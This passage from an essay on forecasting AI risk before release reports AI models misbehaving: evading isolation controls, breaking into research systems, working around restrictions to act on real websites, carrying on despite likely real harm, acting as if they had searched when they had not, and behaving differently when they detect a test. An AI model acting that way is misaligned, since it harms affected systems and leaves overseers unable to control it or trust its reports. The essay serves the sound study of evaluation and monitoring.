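| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

The developers don't know the true failure rate, only that 10,000 tests produced no failures. If the rate were 3 in 10,000, a clean result would occur only about 5% of the time, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of tests. A clean result in 10,000 tests is therefore compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests. OpenAI applies the same rule to samples of 100,000 conversations, in which it can expect to catch a behaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations.

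Testers can find failures faster by writing questions designed to provoke them. But they can't tell from these tests how often those failures will occur in ordinary use, because they don't know how many users will ask such questions.

### Extending the line from small tests

Jones and colleagues measure how likely a question is to produce a bad reply, while an ordinary test records only whether it did. They ask the model the same question many times, or directly calculate the probability that it will give a particular answer. A question that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but this measurement shows a small chance of failure.

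Their method then has four steps:

1. Measure this chance for, say, 1,000 questions of the kind the model will face.
2. Pick out the ten with the highest chance.
3. Plot those ten on a scale on which the extreme values in a sample tend to fall along a straight line. (Statisticians have a theory of extreme values for this purpose.)
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

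The straight line amounts to a simple rule. Write each chance as a power of ten, so that one in a million is 10 to the power −6. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the exponent of the most dangerous one shrinks by a constant proportion. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

| Number of questions | Chance that the most dangerous one gets a bad reply | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
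| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

None of the first 1,000 questions looks alarming, but a set of 100,000 probably contains one that succeeds about once in 60 tries. This is trend extrapolation, the method that did best in the studies of old technology forecasts, applied to the number of uses instead of years.

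To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all sample sizes, 72% were, but a minority were so far off that the average error was about fiftyfold. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a small absolute error could be a large ratio.

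Underestimates matter most because they make a model look safer than it is. The method gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions. Jones and colleagues also applied it to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and it was again more accurate than the bell curve on most measures. However, a model may act differently when carrying out a task than when picking an answer from a list.

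The larger samples were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, so Jones and colleagues could in principle have run the larger tests directly. They expect the trend to hold up to billions of queries, but nobody has checked. The forecasts also assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of questions after release, but attackers change tactics and ordinary users find new uses, as ChatGPT's first users did within a day.

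### OpenAI checks its own forecasts

OpenAI has compared its predictions with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at the company take real conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed, and replace the last reply with one written by the new model. Another AI model checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and after release the same checker measures how often real users get them.

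The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was correct in seven of the same 13. The hard prompts did not cover all the categories, but across all of them the method was right 84% of the time.

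For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the procedure after the model came out. They compared the predicted rates with a forecast that needs no work at all, namely that each misbehaviour would be exactly as common as in the previous model:

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation closer to the truth than "no change" |
|---|---|
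| All 20 | 11 |
| The 11 whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 |
| The 9 whose rate changed less | 3 |

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming no change, much as the cancer specialists failed to beat a base rate. It did better where something had changed. Those are the cases a company most needs to know about, but it can't identify them before release.

The largest error concerned a behavior OpenAI already knew about, in which some models use their web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute the error more to differences between the simulation and the real service than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, their largest error would have been about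 2.5-fold. They also say their audit would have caught the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but this is a hindsight claim about a single case.

These checks are closer to an outcome audit than anything machine-learning authors have done with their impact statements. However, the same AI model marks both the simulated replies and the real ones, so a deception it misses will be absent from both counts, and the forecast will look accurate. The method is also unlikely to catch very rare failures, because one million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including something that happens once in ten million.

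The study leaves out business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files. All 20 of its categories describe what the model writes rather than what happens to the person who reads it.

Outsiders can run a rougher version. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 using OpenAI's own recent data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to the company's other safety checks.

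### Models that recognise a test

Part of the reason for using real conversations is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how others were checking its work:

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Ordinary tests |
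|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning about being checked | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The model usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Spotting a test when asked doesn't mean it would notice one unprompted, but the second row shows that the model often did think about being checked, especially in tests of whether it would cheat or scheme. In those tests, such thoughts were also more likely to affect its decisions. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is too low, and forecasts extrapolated from that rate will carry the same error.

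Models also sometimes treat real situations as tests. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers edited one transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still carried on. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything.

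A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude had worked around a restriction to do so. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier incidents. It then cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

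Tests on the live internet can cause the harm they are meant to predict, while tests without it are less realistic and easier for an AI agent to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having a language model imitate the websites and programs that an agent calls on. In the simplest version, a judge comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulation for the real run 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the model had more material to imitate, including a copy of the original code and records of past responses. The trial covered coding work inside OpenAI, where the company had the original files.

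### A high score and an empty test tube

Even an accurate test of a model may be a poor measure of what people can do with it. By 2025 AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of biology, and specialists had estimated that a man-made epidemic would become five times as likely once AI matched top virologists on such tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models that score well on written tests also help novices with laboratory work.

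One study recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The others had the internet but no AI.

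Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

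So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, and chance alone can produce a gap of that size. The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain or what a model from late 2026 could do.

The eight-week trial does show that a written test is a poor measure of the actual danger. AI gave clear instructions for routine procedures but often got the details wrong when a task required analysing genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the eight weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped. In METR's trial with programmers, experts who knew what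 the tools could do also misjudged how they would affect the people using them.

A company that relies on written tests will therefore probably raise some false alarms. That may be acceptable when the feared harm is an epidemic, but a threshold based on test scores doesn't measure how much the danger has grown.

### Watching the model and stopping it

Since tests can't reveal everything in advance, companies also monitor their models and try to stop them quickly. OpenAI tightened its approach after July 2026, when models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published the new rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The fullest summary is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese.

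| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed-off systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Release | The public | The same training and filters, plus investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI relies on isolating models during research partly because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make them behave. Scale is another reason. It set 10,000 AI agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. If each agent took 1,000 actions, a misbehaviour that occurs once in a million actions would happen about ten times in the project, before any member of the public had used the model.

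Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it in time. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Its researchers can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which may help more because nobody has to decide whether to give the order.

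Collingridge would probably have approved of relying on testing and monitoring instead of long-range forecasts, but stopping a model doesn't undo an attack it has already made or take back instructions it has already given someone. Much of the monitoring also depends on models writing out their intentions as they reason, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may do so less clearly.

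### Safety cases

During the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which other dangerous industries also use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company wants structured safety documents before it continues any of its most advanced training by trial and error. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review of both the model and its safeguards before a model could move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back a release.

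An impact statement lists what might go wrong. The writer of a safety case has to argue that the risk is acceptable and support each step, so critics can challenge specific steps. For example, the writer might argue that three barriers separate a model from the internet and that each fails one time in a hundred. All three would fail together one time in a million if the failures are independent, but they could fail together as often as one time in a hundred if they share a weakness. In July the models used a single internal service both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to get online. After the September gap, OpenAI added two more blocks designed to be independent of each other.

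OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable. Aircraft engineers also have decades of failure records for similar parts, while people writing a safety case for a new model have a short list of incidents and a few thousand or a few million tests. The number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can demonstrate.

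### What companies have to assess by law

Some of this work is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

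In the European Union, companies whose general-purpose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk have to evaluate the models and reduce the risk. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process meant to satisfy both the Californian and the European rules.

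Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

| | What companies assess | What happens later |
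|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Companies report serious incidents to the state and review their framework every year |
| EU code | Four main dangers, with their likelihood and severity | Companies monitor released models, report serious incidents and review their framework every year |
| White House accord | Their own safety controls, with outside auditors | Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 |

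None of the three appears to require companies to publish how their earlier forecasts turned out. Incident reports could reveal harms that a company failed to predict, if somebody compares the reports with its forecasts, but they can't reveal predicted harms that never happened, because those produce no reports. The easiest forecasts to check would be companies' estimates, under the European code, of when their models will reach the next level, since each company will eventually have to decide whether a model has reached it.
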